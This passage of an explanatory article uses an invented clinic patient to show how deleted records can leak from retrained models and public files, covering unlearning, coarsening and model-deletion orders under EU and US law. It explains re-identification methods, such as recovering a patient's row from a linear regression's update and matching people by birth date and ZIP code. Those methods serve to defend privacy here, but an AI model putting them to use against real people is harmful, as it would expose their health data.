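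In a linear regression, though, a patient's contribution is the model's error on her multiplied by her row. The intercept entry equals that error, so dividing the contribution by it gives the row. Newatia and colleagues argue that reconstructing records from sums of such contributions is difficult in practice. That is plausible for a large network and many deletions at once, but not for a small model and a single patient.

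**Grouping.** If the clinic deletes ten patients together and the total falls by 90 visits, an observer can't tell from that drop alone how many were Mina's. An attacker who made the other nine requests could, by subtracting nine known values. Grouping also leaves fewer releases to compare. For a patient who stays in the data, twelve retrainings a year at ε = 0.1 each give a total ε of at most 1.2, while 200 could give as much as 20.

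The drawback of processing deletions in batches is delay. The GDPR requires organisations to erase data "without undue delay", although Newatia and colleagues read it as allowing temporary storage for unlearning. While Mina's record waits for the next batch, someone could steal the original, which is easier than reconstructing it.

A clinic can protect deleted records by training its model on coarser data, because a model can't reveal a birth date it was never given. In the invented ZIP code of 25,000 adults, 65 per cent shared their full birth date and sex with nobody else, but almost everyone shared their birth year and sex with someone. Safe Harbor goes further. According to Rijo's *Explaining de-identification* (2026), hospitals may keep only the year of any date, must put everyone aged 90 or over into one group, and may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code only if more than 20,000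 people live in that area.

Rijo adds that a hospital can remove everything on the list and still fail the rule if it knows that what remains could identify someone. This would apply to a rural clinic with the only local case of a rare condition. Coarsening also does little when everyone in a small group has the same diagnosis. If all five women in the data with Mina's birth year and area have epilepsy, an attacker who knows that she was a patient learns her diagnosis without knowing which row is hers.

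**Public files.** If a state published birth years instead of full dates, about 156 people in that ZIP code would match a row like Mina's, rather than one or two. Researchers and officials who use birth dates to match voters across lists would also lose accuracy. Redaction doesn't change copies that people already have, so an attacker with last year's voter file would still have the full dates. Georgia's redaction of its ballot records has the same limit.

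Of these steps, coarsening seems the most worthwhile for a clinic. It reduces accuracy little when age predicts as well as birth date, it needs no cooperation from anyone else, and it still works after somebody has copied the model. It works poorly for language models, whose inputs are the notes themselves. TRACE tested noise, pruning and further training, with mostly disappointing results, so there is no easy substitute for those models.

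### Orders to delete models

Regulators can also require a company to destroy the model itself. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first did so in 2019, in a settlement with Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected data from Facebook users. The order covered "any algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part, from" that data (quoted by the law firm Mintz, 2024).

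In January 2021 the FTC applied the remedy to Everalbum, a photo-storage company, requiring it to delete facial recognition technology it had improved with improperly obtained photographs. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel quote a statement welcoming this as a "course correction", because commissioners had earlier voted to let companies keep technology that drew much of its value from such data.

Lee's law article *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes how other regulators and private litigants have since taken up the remedy, and how it has expanded beyond cases where a company collected the data unlawfully.

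Destroying the model ends attacks on it more reliably than any unlearning method, as long as nobody else has a copy. But these deletion orders punish companies for how they obtained or used data. They don't give a patient like Mina, whose clinic collected her record lawfully, a right to have the model deleted when she leaves.

The FTC may now use the remedy less. On 30 March 2026, the day it announced a settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match, Commissioner Mark Meador said that deleting data and algorithms was among "the more extreme measures", but added that every option remained open, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. In June the FTC still ordered an education company to delete stored data it didn't need, after a breach that exposed more than 10.1 million students, as reported in Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To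 Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026).

### Who must be able to identify the person

In the EU, the right to erasure covers a model or table left over after a deletion only if it still counts as personal data. Under the EDPB's 2024 opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting training data from it is insignificant. In judging that chance, regulators have to consider all the means that the organisation or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

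On 4 September 2025, in EDPS v SRB, the EU Court of Justice considered whose point of view decides whether data are personal. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that handles failing banks, had collected comments from people affected by a bank's collapse, replaced their names with codes, and passed the comments to a consultancy. The Board argued that it didn't have to tell people about the transfer if the consultancy could not identify them.

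The court accepted that the same information can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. It still ruled against the Board on the duty to inform, because that duty arose when the Board collected the comments, and the Board could identify the people who wrote them.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted for public consultation on 7 July, apply the ruling. An organisation has to ask who might realistically get hold of the data, including hackers and dishonest employees, and what each could do with it. A legal ban on identifying people can count as a barrier unless there is evidence that people ignore it, but a contract alone can't. If the organisation is likely to pass the data to someone who could identify people, the data is personal for both.

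An outside researcher who receives only the regression's 11 parameters may be unable to learn anything about Mina, so the model may be anonymous for that researcher. But the clinic has the remaining rows and can calculate hers, so the old model is probably still personal data when the clinic holds it. An organisation could therefore lawfully share a model as anonymous and still have to deal with it when someone asks for erasure.

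The draft also requires the likelihood of identification to be insignificant for every person, and it counts a technique as successful even if it works on only one. d'Entremont and colleagues judged Google's search data by an average rate across all their targets. Under the draft, that average would not be enough if the attacker could tell which matches were right.

The EDPB's guidelines require enough confidence to treat a person differently, but set no percentage. In one of their examples, someone infers the salaries of a company's staff but can be confident only that one is right, without knowing which. The EDPB doesn't treat this as identification. An attacker whose names are right 62 per cent of the time falls somewhere between this example and clear identification.

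For deleted records, the most useful part of the draft is a comparison that tests whether a guess about Mina depends on her data. The organisation produces the model or table once with her record and once without it, then checks whether the guess works equally well both times. If it does, the guess came from the population and not from her. Retraining without her to see whether an attack gets weaker uses the same idea.

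But an organisation can run this test only while it still has the original records. If it has deleted them, the EDPB lets it show instead that someone could have drawn the same conclusion from general knowledge or from data about the population at large. This is harder to show convincingly for an unusual patient. A clinic that plans to erase its records and keep its model should run the test first.

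California instead puts duties on whoever holds the data. Rijo explains that a business may treat information as deidentified if the information can't reasonably be used to infer anything about a particular consumer, and the business takes steps to prevent re-identification, publicly commits not to attempt it, and requires every recipient by contract to do the same. Those promises restrain a company that bought the clinic's model, but not someone who stole it.

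The EU rules may still change, because the European Commission has proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other laws. Member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they want to keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, the practice of replacing names with codes. The Council, which represents the member states, must now negotiate the final text with the European Parliament and the Commission.
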